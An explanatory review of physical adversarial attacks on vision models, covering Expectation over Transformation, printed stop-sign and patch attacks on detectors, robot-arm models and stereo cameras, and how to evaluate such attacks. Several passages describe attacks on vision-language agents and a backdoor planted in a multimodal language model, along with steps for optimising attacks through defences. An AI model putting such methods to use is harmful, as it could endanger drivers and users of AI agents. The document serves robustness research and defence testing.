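In 2017 OpenAI altered a photo of a cat so that Inception v3 labelled it a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat". On an image 299 pixels wide, the classifier's usual input, that zoom moves each edge by about a third of a pixel. OpenAI then optimised the alteration over randomly rescaled copies of the picture, and the resulting image kept its false label at every scale in the chosen range. The same method worked with random rotations, shifts, noise and brightness changes.

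### The objective of Expectation over Transformation

An ordinary targeted attack raises the probability of the attacker's label on one exact image, whereas Expectation over Transformation (EOT) raises it on average over many transformed versions. Athalye and colleagues write the objective as

maximise over x′: E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

where y is the attacker's label, P is the probability the model gives it, and E is an average over transformations t from a distribution that the attacker chooses. The second term is a penalty for visible change. Here d is the colour difference between the attacked and clean images after the same transformation, on a scale that roughly matches human perception. A larger λ gives a fainter perturbation that fools the model less reliably.

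Because of the logarithm, a transformation that leaves the attacker's label with a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6 to the average, while one that leaves it at 0.9 contributes −0.1. Raising a low probability therefore improves the average more than raising a high one by the same amount, though some low probabilities may remain.

The attacker can't average over every possible transformation, so they draw a few at random, compute the gradient for each, move x′ in the average direction and repeat with new draws. Athalye and colleagues used 40 views per step for rendered 3D objects. Rendering was slow, so they reused up to 32 of those views in the next step.

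If the distribution includes blur, the perturbation automatically becomes coarser. The gradient passes back through the blur to reach the pixels, and the blur weakens its high spatial frequencies by the same factor as in the forward pass. The optimisation therefore puts more of the perturbation into lower frequencies, which the blur weakens less.

### Success rates in simulation and in photographs

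Athalye and colleagues made 1,000 flat adversarial images with randomly chosen target labels, and tested each under 1,000 new transformations drawn from the distribution used to build it. They also made 200 textures for rendered objects, one for each of 20 target labels on each of 10 objects, and tested every texture in 100 random poses. They then 3D-printed a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each.

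| Test | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 rendered textures, simulated | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, photographs | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, photographs | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The transformations alone can't explain these results. They did cause errors on clean images. The model classified only 70.0% of the transformed flat originals correctly, but gave them the attacker's label just 0.01% of the time. It also classified the unaltered printed objects correctly in every photograph.

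Two printed objects are too few to estimate how much of an attack's simulated success carries over to the real world. Their average success rate of 70.5% is about 85% of the simulated 83.4%, but Athalye and colleagues report no simulated rate for the two printed textures, which they optimised for wider lighting and colour changes than the other 200. Success also varied greatly between the simulated textures, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points. Taking 100 photographs of a turtle gives a good estimate for that turtle, but not for other objects. The usual 95% margin of error for an average of two values, 82 and 59, is ±146 points, which covers every possible success rate.

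The photographs may also favour different views from those in the renderings. Athalye and colleagues got their viewpoints by walking around the objects and moving them up and down, so they avoid calling the viewpoints random.

### Robustness and visible size

An attack usually needs a larger perturbation to withstand more transformations. Athalye and colleagues found that withstanding rotations of up to 30° takes a smaller perturbation than withstanding rotation, shifts and rescaling together. By their measure, the average colour change per pixel was about 100 times larger for the rendered objects than for the flat images, so the success rates of 83% for the rendered objects and 96% for the flat images aren't directly comparable.

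An attack of fixed size succeeds less often when it has to work across many views. Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate roof patch for each of 24 aerial images and compared these with a single patch optimised over 855 other views. All the patches were two metres wide and optimised without printing constraints. The separate patches succeeded on all 24 images and the single patch on 58%. Shrestha and colleagues treat the 100% as an upper bound, not as the success rate of a usable attack, because they tested each separate patch on the image it was made for.

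In the same study's detector tests, a control decal of equal size succeeded between half and nine tenths as often as the adversarial decal. Against the FCOS detector, the adversarial decal succeeded on 5.3% of vehicles and the control on 4.9%. A report on an optimised patch should therefore state the patch's size, show what it looks like and include a control of the same size. For a perturbation spread over the whole image, the report should give ε and a full-resolution sample.

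### Transformations that the attacker did not prepare for

Optimising an attack for one transformation can also help it withstand others. Wu and colleagues optimised adversarial images only for Gaussian noise, by averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step, with σ = 15 and ε = 15. They built the images on one classifier, DenseNet-121, and tested them on another, ResNet-34. The images withstood noise much better than ordinary adversarial images did, and rotation, blur and JPEG compression better too.

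The extra robustness didn't require more computation. In a separate test on the same two classifiers, an ordinary attack and the noise-optimised attack each used 100 gradient calculations. The ordinary attack took 100 steps and fooled ResNet-34 on 60% of images, while the noise-optimised attack took five steps of 20 copies each and fooled it on 87%.

Wu and colleagues suggest that averaging removes small local fluctuations from the gradient. That fits the earlier evidence that ordinary adversarial images often lie in a narrow region of images the model misreads. An image that stays misread under noise must lie in a wider region, where a mild blur or compression is also less likely to correct the model's answer.

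Only some transformations bring this benefit. Yuan and Zhang optimised patches for different subsets of the EOT transformations and tested them in 3D reconstructions of real scenes. Patches optimised only for blur, noise and JPEG had almost no success at most distances and viewing angles, while those optimised for changes in position, scale, rotation and perspective did nearly as well across angles as patches optimised for all the transformations. Hingun and colleagues likewise found that adding colour jitter and noise during optimisation made little difference to results on their road-sign benchmark.

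The two findings are compatible. Wu and colleagues compared their images with ordinary adversarial images and counted any wrong label, so even a modest improvement was detectable. Yuan and Zhang counted only the attacker's chosen label, and their camera moved around the object, which shifts and narrows the whole pattern, whereas noise changes pixel values without moving the pattern.

Robustness may not even extend to a stronger version of the same transformation. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked a vision-language model that answered questions about 126 photographs containing text. They ran several attacks at ε = 8 and scored each image by the most damaging one. At first, none of the attacks covered JPEG qualities below 60. They then added one optimised for qualities from 10 to 95.

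| JPEG quality | Accuracy, attacks covering quality 60 and above | Accuracy after adding the wider attack | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.9% | 47.1% | 0.8 |
| 30 | 60.1% | 51.9% | 8.2 |
| 20 | 66.9% | 57.1% | 9.8 |

The middle columns show how a test can exaggerate the benefit of strong compression. Moving from quality 50 to quality 20 seemed to raise accuracy by 19 points before the extra attack was added, but by only 10 afterwards. Some drop in accuracy was likely, because the score is based on the most damaging attack and adding another can never raise it. But accuracy fell by less than one point at quality 50, which is close to the range the other attacks already covered, so the drops at 20 and 30 probably come from the added attack's wider range. The remaining 10-point gain could reflect real protection, or it could shrink further against an attack built for quality 20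 alone.

### Attackers who know the transformation

Some attackers know exactly which transformation their image will undergo. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) optimised their attack for a real printer and phone camera. They printed an adversarial image, photographed it, cropped the photograph and gave it to a classifier. They then computed the gradient from the photograph and applied it to the digital file, as though printing and photography had left the image unchanged. This shortcut, called a straight-through estimator, works if brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph. They repeated the cycle 12 times for each perturbation budget.

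With ε = 4, the model misread all six photographs of the prepared images, compared with three of six for an attack optimised only on files. It also misread one of the six clean images, so the prepared attack caused at most five errors. Xu and colleagues made 113 printouts but used only six images, one printer and one phone. If both groups of six had the same true error rate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The same pattern appeared at ε = 8, which makes chance a less plausible explanation, although that test used the same images. The study shows that faint perturbations can be built to survive a particular printer and camera. It is unknown whether they would survive another camera or different light, and Xu and colleagues propose adding EOT to make them more robust to such changes.

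The destruction rate leaves out errors that appear only after the transformation, which matters more when the attack was optimised for that transformation. Of six images with ε = 4 that were optimised for the camera, three failed to fool the model as digital files, but the model misclassified all six when they were photographed. The destruction rate would therefore leave out half of these attacks. The attack success rate after the transformation would count all six, so it is a better measure for attacks of this kind.

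Lin and colleagues compared a prepared and a less prepared attacker on a simulated shopping page. An AI agent had to choose a requested product from five photographs, and the attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product with ε = 64. That change is visible, but two annotators could still identify the products. The less prepared attacker knew the agent's model and had optimised the image for the kinds of random compression, rescaling, noise and blur that a website might apply. The prepared attacker also knew the exact defence and optimised the image through it. The prepared attacker succeeded more often, perhaps partly because it took at least 60 further steps and kept the best of several attempts.

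*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports the largest recovery. The attacker first planted a backdoor (a hidden weakness) in the part of the model that passes image information to the language model, then triggered it with an optimised image. The backdoor may make recovery easier than for an ordinary adversarial example. Lin and colleagues also cite an earlier attack on vision-language agents, PRAC, which recovered only partly.

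| Attack | Transformation | Measure | Without preparing for it | Optimised through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | JPEG, quality 60 | Wrong choices | 60.0% | 91.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | Noise, σ = 16 | Wrong choices | 60.4% | 87.9% |
| *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack* | Gaussian blur | Attack success | 0.0% at σ ≥ 1 | 97.0–98.0% |
| *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack* | JPEG | Attack success | 0.0% | 82.5–93.0% |
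| PRAC | JPEG, quality 75 | Attack success | 21.6% | 53.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, ε = 4 | Print and photograph | Images misread | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Choosing the transformation at random doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can use EOT to average over the random choices. *DRIFT* (2025) tested JPEG and BaRT, a defence that applies random combinations of transformations, against prepared attacks with ε = 4. With either defence, the models classified almost none of the attacked images correctly.

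### Running a test with a prepared attacker

To find out whether a transformation protects a model, the tester has to attack the transformation and the model together:

1. Treat the transformation as the first layer of the model. Gradients pass through Gaussian blur and contrast changes directly.
2. For noise and other random transformations, average the gradient over several fresh draws at every step.
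3. For JPEG rounding or a real print, run the actual process forwards. When computing the gradient, use a straight-through estimator or a smooth approximation.
4. Run the ordinary attack as well and keep the stronger result for each image. If the transformation is random, choose between the two on one set of draws and score the winner on another, because picking the better of two noisy results inflates the success rate.
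5. Continue for three times as many steps, then repeat with a larger ε. If success keeps rising with more steps, the attack wasn't finished. If it falls with a larger ε, the optimisation is probably failing.

An experiment by Shrestha and colleagues shows why the last check matters. Their first attack on the segmentation model UPerNet-Swin-T succeeded on 0.5% of vehicles, about the same as a control decal. But the optimisation had gone wrong, raising the quantity it was meant to reduce by 8%, so the low success rate didn't show that the model was immune. After the researchers changed the objective and the way the patch stored its colours, the attack succeeded on 5.9% of vehicles, compared with 0.3% for the control. Even a well-run attack gives only an upper limit on a model's accuracy under attack, because a better attack may exist.

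### Which transformations to hold out

A test of an attack's robustness should include transformations that its maker didn't use. Athalye and colleagues tested their flat images on new random draws from the same distribution they had used for optimisation. Their results show that the optimisation worked within that distribution, but the researchers note that EOT guarantees nothing outside it. If a patch is optimised for mild noise and Gaussian blur with σ from 0 to 1, a useful test would add σ = 1.5, disc-shaped blur, JPEG compression and changes of perspective. It would report results for these held-out conditions separately from the results for the original ones. The tester should choose the held-out conditions before building the attack and leave the attack unchanged after seeing the results.

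In a test of a defence, by contrast, the attacker should optimise for the exact transformation the defence uses, such as a blur with σ = 1 that a company plans to apply to every image. Holding that blur out would measure how well the defence works against attackers who don't know about it. The report should therefore state whether the attacker knew the model, the type and strength of the transformation and, for a physical test, the printer and camera.

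*MissClick* (2026) describes attacks on models that locate the right place to click on a screen. JPEG compression and mild Gaussian blur each cut the success rate of its untargeted attack on one model, OS-Atlas, from 75% to below 21%. The paper claims this protection only against attacks that took no account of the preprocessing. Accuracy on clean screenshots also fell, from 84.2% to 79.3% with JPEG and 80.8% with blur. A company that adopted the blur would therefore lose 3.4 percentage points of accuracy in normal use, and an attacker might still remove the protection by adding a blur step to the optimisation.

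## Distance, angle and motion in road and robot tests

As a car approaches a road sign, the sign grows in the camera's image and moves towards the edge. Testing a grid of blur and contrast settings reproduces neither change, because the sign stays the same size and in the same place.

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide spans 150 pixels at 5 metres (1,000 × 0.75 / 5) and 30 pixels at 25 metres. Suppose an attacker designs a pattern on an image of the sign 300 pixels wide, with stripes that repeat every four pixels, or 75 times across the sign. At 5 metres, each repeat covers two pixels, the minimum needed to show one light and one dark stripe. At 25 metres, each pixel averages two and a half repeats, and the pattern disappears. To be visible at 25 metres, a pattern can repeat at most 15 times across the sign, or once every 5 centimetres.

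Blur can imitate this loss of detail if it is strong enough. Shrinking the sign from 300 pixels wide to 30 averages blocks of 10 × 10 pixels, which spreads each point about as much as a Gaussian blur with σ = 2.9. But a test that only blurs still shows the model a sign 300 pixels wide, and detectors often miss small signs even when they are unaltered. To imitate distance, the tester has to shrink the sign, place it in a scene and repeat the test with a clean sign.

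The sign also moves across the image as the camera approaches. If it stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, it appears 120 pixels from the centre of the image at 25 metres and 600 pixels at 5 metres. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, found that their first patterns failed as soon as the object moved from its original place in the image. Many detectors divide the image into cells and make separate predictions for each, so a pattern has to work in every cell it passes through.

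A moving car also spends more time at some sizes than at others. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, worked out how many frames show the sign at each size. For a car at constant speed v, the number of frames per pixel of width is

ηLf / (vs²)

where η is the frame rate, L the sign's real width, f the focal length and s its width in the image. At 25 miles per hour and 20 frames a second, the car in the example takes 36 frames to get from 25 metres to 5. Half of them show the sign between 30 and 50 pixels wide. Earlier attackers who used EOT drew sizes uniformly, which would put only a sixth of the training images in that range.

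### Printed stop signs at two distances

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested how distance affects attacks on printed signs. They photographed stop signs from a car, then altered 100 of the pictures to fool the detector YOLO and another 30 to fool a traffic-sign classifier. For the fast method they used ε = 51, about three times the largest value Kurakin and colleagues used, to show that even strong attacks fail. They printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres from a full-sized sign. The table gives the destruction rates, the shares of attacks that no longer worked in the photographs. L-BFGS is a slower search that usually finds smaller changes.

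| Model attacked | Method | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Fast | 78% | 82% |
| Detector | Iterative | 32% | 86% |
| Detector | L-BFGS | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | Fast | 70% | 22% |
| Classifier | Iterative | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 90% | 100% |

The published rates are consistent with counting only the signs whose clean prints the model could read at the same distance, which is an unusual denominator. For the detector, there were 65 of these at 0.5 metres and 28 at 1.5 metres, so 32% corresponds to 21 of 65 and 86% to 24 of 28. This controls for signs the model could not read even without an attack, but the 28 still readable at 1.5 metres were probably the clearest. Across all 100 signs, the iterative attack reduced detections from 65 to 29 at 0.5 metres and from 28 to 27 at 1.5 metres, where the detector missed most of the clean signs too.

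The fast attack on the classifier became more effective with distance. Lu and colleagues suggest that its pattern was coarser and therefore easier for the camera to pick up from further away. They think an attack works best at one distance and gets weaker on either side. This explanation is consistent with the sign covering fewer pixels at greater distances, but the evidence is weak. The two rates correspond to 14 of 20 signs and 2 of 9, and their 95% Wilson intervals (48 to 85% and 6 to 55%) overlap.

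For the drive-by test, the researchers fixed large prints over a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a webcam on the windscreen. The detector processed two frames a second and rarely misread an attacked sign. In one pass it labelled a sign "sports ball" in two frames and read it correctly in the rest. The researchers attributed the error mainly to low resolution. They give no frame counts. At 25 miles per hour, the detector would process one frame every 5.6 metres, so the test could miss an attack that works only over a short stretch of road.

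Angle also had an effect. In the laboratory, with the camera about 20 centimetres from a poster, the detector misclassified an attacked stop sign as a toilet from only one angle. It classified the clean sign correctly from every angle tested.

Lu and colleagues concluded that "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances", and named autonomous vehicles in particular. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because they didn't optimise any attack for more than one distance or angle. They also acknowledge that their attack on the detector changed outputs that had nothing to do with the stop sign, which was wasted effort. They leave open whether somebody could build a pattern that works from many views.

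### Cropped signs and whole scenes

Eykholt and colleagues' 2017 attack on road-sign classifiers worked from many distances and angles. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on that study's photographs and videos. Both detected the attacked stop signs about as well as real ones.

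Their explanation applies to any test on cropped images. The classifier received only the sign, cut out of the frame and resized to 32 × 32 pixels. In the example above, resizing would make the 150-pixel sign at 5 metres and the 30-pixel sign at 25 metres the same size, which removes most of the effect of distance. An accurate crop also removes much of the effect of angle. A detector has to locate the sign, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern's position and scale vary slightly each time it reaches the part that assigns labels. The detector's input also includes the sign's surroundings, which a close crop leaves out.

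Lu and colleagues did not rule out patterns that could fool a detector across scales, angles and lighting, but wrote that "there is currently no evidence that such patterns exist."

Eykholt and colleagues provided some the following year. They placed and rotated the sign at random at every step of the optimisation, and lowered the highest probability the detector gave to a stop sign anywhere in the scene. They also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, because their first patterns were pixelated and became less effective with distance. They produced a poster that covers the whole sign and a pair of stickers that cover two strips of it. They optimised both against YOLO v2 and also ran the videos through Faster R-CNN. The table shows how often each detector missed the sign.

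| Detector | Attack | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 202 of 236 frames (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) |
| YOLO v2 | Stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

These results show that a printed pattern can fool a detector from a moving camera. The size of the effect is unclear because the tables give no miss rate for a clean sign, and each cell covers a few seconds of video in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Recording also began only 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the attack failed when distance, poor light or a sharp angle left only the sign's shape, colour and lettering visible. They suggest that an attacker might then have to change the sign's outline.

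### From missed frames to a missed stop sign

A per-frame miss rate gives every frame equal weight, but a car's behaviour depends on which frames the detector misses the object in. Driving software usually includes a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame and keeps it for a while after the detector loses it. One setting that Wang and colleagues tested drops an object only after 40 misses in a row. If the detector has a 90% chance of missing the object in each frame, independently of the others, the chance that it misses the object in a given run of 40 frames is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on driving AI, cites an estimate that even a 98% attack success rate per frame may not be enough to affect tracking.

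Missing a sign at 45 metres does no harm if the car detects it at 30, but detecting it only at 5 metres is too late if the car needs 15 metres to stop. According to Wang and colleagues' figures, a car at 30 miles per hour needs about that distance, so Eykholt and colleagues' videos started after a car at that speed should have begun to brake.

*AD²* (2026) distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop tests of driving systems. In an open-loop test, the system runs on recorded data, so its decisions don't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the system drives a real or simulated car, and each decision changes the next image. Blur grids and all tests on finished video are open-loop.

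Wang and colleagues printed five published stop-sign attacks, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often the detector missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then used those miss rates in a closed-loop simulation of a car, with the usual software doing the tracking, planning and braking. No attack made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed, even though the attacks had an average per-frame success rate of about 45% and the best reached 71.2%.

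That best figure overstates the attack even as a measure of the detector. The attack used Eykholt and colleagues' method against YOLO v2, which often misses a distant stop sign anyway:

| Distance | Clean sign missed | Attacked sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m (four stretches) | 100% | 100% |
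| Average of all nine stretches | 66.4% | 71.2% |

A clean sign scores 66.4% on the same measure, so the attack added about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, where a car would have to decide to brake, the detector detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

The simulation dropped detections at random, frame by frame, whereas real misses tend to come in long runs, as they did with Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's vase. Long runs make a tracker lose track of an object, so the simulation may have made the attacks look weaker than they are.

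Attacks designed for the whole system were much more effective. Wang and colleagues sampled each sign size s with probability proportional to 1/s², to match how sizes are distributed as a car approaches, and kept only the sizes that occur between the point where the sign is first detected and the point where the car can no longer stop. For the attack in the table, these changes raised the miss rate from 71.2% to 87.8% overall and from 33.1% to 84.6% within those critical distances. The simulated car then ran the stop sign in all ten runs at 25 miles per hour, compared with none before. Across three attacks, the average violation rate was about 70% with both changes, compared with 20% and 28% when each was used alone.

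A tester without a car or a driving simulator can still learn more from a video than its average miss rate. Plotting misses against distance, alongside those for a clean sign on the same route, shows whether the attack works at the distances where the car has to react. If the tester keeps the frames in order, they can also apply the tracker's rule and count how often the attack would have made the tracker drop the sign.

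### Commercial traffic-sign systems

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested printed attacks on four recent car models from popular brands. The cars recognise signs and display them to the driver. The researchers didn't know which models the cars' software used, so they built the attacks on two public detectors and relied on them to carry over. They drove towards each sign from about 50 metres away on the roof of a car park, three times for each combination of car, sign and attack. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never hid the sign. In the other two, it hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks carried over to other models.

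One likely reason is memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. For such a car, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once. If an approach has m such moments, with success rates p₁ to pₘ, then

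hiding succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

a false sign appears with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ)

If an attack has a 50% success rate at each of five moments, it has a 3% chance of succeeding at all five and a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. For the attack in the table above, the per-frame average over the last 30 metres is 56.8%, but Wang and colleagues estimate a success rate of 6.6% against a car with memory. The formula can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. One earlier paper's hiding attack did about three times as well per frame as its false sign, but with memory taken into account, the hiding attack succeeded 45.1% of the time and the false sign 87.6%.

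Memory can't explain all the failures, because the one car without it also resisted all six attacks that the team tried on it. Those attacks may not have transferred to its model. The tests also ran at 5 miles per hour, the car park's limit. Covering 50 metres takes 22 seconds at that speed, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 miles per hour, so the cars had about five times as long to detect the sign. The team ran each combination only three times, and zero successes in three independent trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. However, 28 combinations without a single success make a high rate across all of them very unlikely.

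Other studies show that such systems aren't safe in general. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) scored false stop signs by whether a simulated car stopped. Its own attack succeeded in every trial. The earlier attacks it tested always failed, even though a false sign has to work only once and the car used the same detector that one of them had targeted.

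*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) says a main reason to run closed-loop tests on real hardware is that an attack can fool a detector without affecting the car.

### Robot arms

The natural measure of an attack on a robot arm is whether the arm completes its task. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a patch covering about 5% of the image to attack vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They optimised one version of the patch on videos from a simulator and another on videos of real robots, then tested both on a different model.

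| Model under attack | No patch | Patch from simulated video | Patch from real video |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-oft | 97.00% | 43.50% | 61.50% |
| π₀ | 92.00% | 86.00% | 83.50% |

The figures are the shares of tasks that the robot completed, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The last column, which the paper labels "physical", shows how well a patch made from real footage carries over to simulated scenes. It doesn't measure how a printed patch performs on a real robot, because all these runs took place in a simulator.

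Lu and colleagues give two reasons why the patches from real video did worse. Real footage contains more clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion, and a real robot's smoothed movements and mechanical slack can absorb some wrong decisions. The first reason is plausible, but the second can't explain the results in the table because no real robot took part in those runs. A simpler explanation is that the researchers optimised the real-video patch on a model trained on real robots and the other patch on a model trained for the simulator's tasks, which gave the other patch an advantage in the simulator. The gap disappeared for π₀, whose design differs most from those two models.

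In their small test on a real robot, they repeated three tasks three times, and the robot failed every time with the patch in view. This is some evidence that the attack works outside the simulator, but far too little to show whether it works better or worse there.

The camera's distance probably matters for robots as well, because a printed patch that fills 10% of the view fills 2.5% from twice as far away. When the researchers optimised patches from real video, OpenVLA-oft completed 79.75% of tasks with a patch covering 3% of the image and 20.75% with one covering 10%.

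### Depth from two cameras

Some cars, drones and robots use a stereo camera, which estimates depth by comparing two views. If the lenses are a distance B apart and the focal length is f, a point at depth Z appears in the two images at positions that differ by

d = fB / Z

This difference is the disparity. To find it, the software takes a small area of one image and looks for the best match along the same row of the other.

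A repeating pattern matches well at several disparities. Suppose the lenses are 12 centimetres apart, the focal length is 1,000 pixels, and the back of a van 10 metres away has stripes that repeat every 4 centimetres. The true disparity is 12 pixels and the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, so disparities of 8 and 16 pixels match almost equally well. A disparity of 8 would put the van at 15 metres, and 16 would put it at 7.5.

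*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue et al., 2026) showed that an attacker can use simple patterns, without machine learning, to make stereo cameras misjudge distance. The paper traces the weakness to how the cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, which can affect which points the software matches between the two images. Neural networks that estimate depth from two views had a similar weakness. With one commercial camera, the ZED2, the attack made obstacles seem up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system, and in a simulator the attack worked at up to 40 kilometres per hour.

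According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Regularly spaced objects such as fence bars can cause the same error as the projected pattern, without any attacker.

A single-image blur test can't reveal this weakness, because neither image is misleading by itself. A classifier could label the van correctly in both, blurred or not. Blurring both views equally lowers the contrast of the stripes but leaves their spacing unchanged, so the false matches remain until the stripes fade into the noise.

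Distance also affects this attack differently from one that depends on fine detail. As the car approaches, the disparity and the spacing of the stripes grow at the same rate, so in the example the false matches put the van at 1.5 or 0.75 times its true distance for as long as the camera can resolve the stripes. Testing for such errors in software requires two views of the same scene, with each object shifted between them by the disparity for its depth, and with separate noise for each camera. Using one blurred image for both views would give a disparity of zero everywhere, which corresponds to an infinite distance.

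## Lighting and printed colour in tests of adversarial patches

A patch pasted into a photograph in software keeps the colours of its image file, however dark the scene is. A printed patch is lit by the same light as the object behind it and can show only colours that the printer's inks can produce. Tests that ignore these differences can make an attack look about twice as successful as it does when the patch is rendered carefully.

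### How REAP fits a patch to a sign

*REAP*, the road-sign benchmark by Hingun and colleagues, has a separate correction for each of its 14,651 signs. The signs come from 8,433 photographs in a public collection of street scenes, which marks the pixels that belong to each sign. A program traces the outline of those pixels, fits an ellipse or polygon to it and picks four reference points. These determine the perspective transform that tilts the patch to match the sign. The researchers checked every result by eye and corrected mistakes. Triangular signs have only three corners, so they get a simpler transform that can stretch and skew the patch but can't shrink its far side.

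Each sign also has a contrast value α and a brightness value β, and the program changes every pixel value P of the patch to

P′ = αP + β

To estimate α and β, the program pools the red, green and blue values of all the sign's pixels. β is the 20th percentile of these values, and α is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles divided by 255, the full range from black to white. If the two percentiles are 40 and 120 on a stop sign in the shade, then α = 80/255, or 0.31, and β = 40, so black parts of the patch become a grey of 40 and white parts a grey of 120.

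The program relights the patch, tilts it and pastes it over the sign. It uses the same α and β across the whole sign and for all three colours, so it can't reproduce a shadow that covers half the sign or the orange tint of evening light. It also needs a surface with both light and dark parts. On a plain grey car door, the pixel values are all similar, so the formula would give a very small α and make the patch look faint even in full sun.

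### Comparison with a simple synthetic test

Hingun and colleagues also built a test of a kind common in earlier papers. They took one drawing of each kind of sign, added a patch, rotated the sign by up to 15° and pasted it at a random place in a street photograph without adjusting the lighting. They compared this test with a version of REAP that groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size. To make the comparison fair, they set the confidence thresholds so that each detector missed the same share of unpatched signs in both tests.

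The table shows the attack success rates. The small patch is 10 by 10 inches (25 by 25 centimetres), and the large one is made of two pieces, each 10 by 20 inches. The hardened detectors were trained on patched images with the correct labels.

| Detector | Small patch, synthetic | Small patch, REAP | Large patch, synthetic | Large patch, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
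| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, hardened | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, hardened | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |

The synthetic test gave higher attack success rates throughout. With the large patch, it also showed little of the benefit of hardening. Hardening lowered the success rate against Faster R-CNN by less than one percentage point in the synthetic test, but by 28 points on REAP.

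Hingun and colleagues conclude that synthetic success rates don't predict those on REAP, and that even the rankings of the sign classes don't match. For example, against Faster R-CNN, the small patch had a higher success rate on circles than on medium-sized rectangles in the synthetic test (98.8% and 50.8%), but a lower one on REAP (26.2% and 34.0%). Over all the classes, though, the published rankings for this patch agree better than the conclusion suggests. Their rank correlation is between 0.8 and 0.9 for both Faster R-CNN and YOLOF, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

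The bigger problem is that the synthetic success rates cluster near 100%. Against YOLOF, the small patch scored 100% on seven classes in the synthetic test, but its rates on those classes in REAP ranged from 25% to 89%. A synthetic test may therefore identify the classes on which an attack does badly, but it is little help in judging how well the attack works on the others.

Leaving relighting out of the REAP benchmark raised attack success by 14 points against Faster R-CNN and by 23 against YOLOF. Simplifying the geometry had less effect. On a detection score from 0 to 100, replacing the perspective transform with a simple shift and resize lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 3 points and YOLOF's by 1, while leaving out relighting lowered them by 14 and 17.

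Lighting still explains less than half of the gap between the two tests, which is 34 points for Faster R-CNN and 50 for YOLOF. The rest probably comes from differences such as the signs' size, dirt and partly hidden edges, and from arbitrary settings in the synthetic test. Adjusting the rotation range alone changed success rates by as much as 20 to 40 points for many signs.

### Why contrast matters for a patch but not for a whole image

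The effect of lighting on REAP may not contradict Kurakin and colleagues' 2016 finding that contrast and brightness changes destroyed few attacks. They changed the whole image at once, which altered both the picture and the perturbation.

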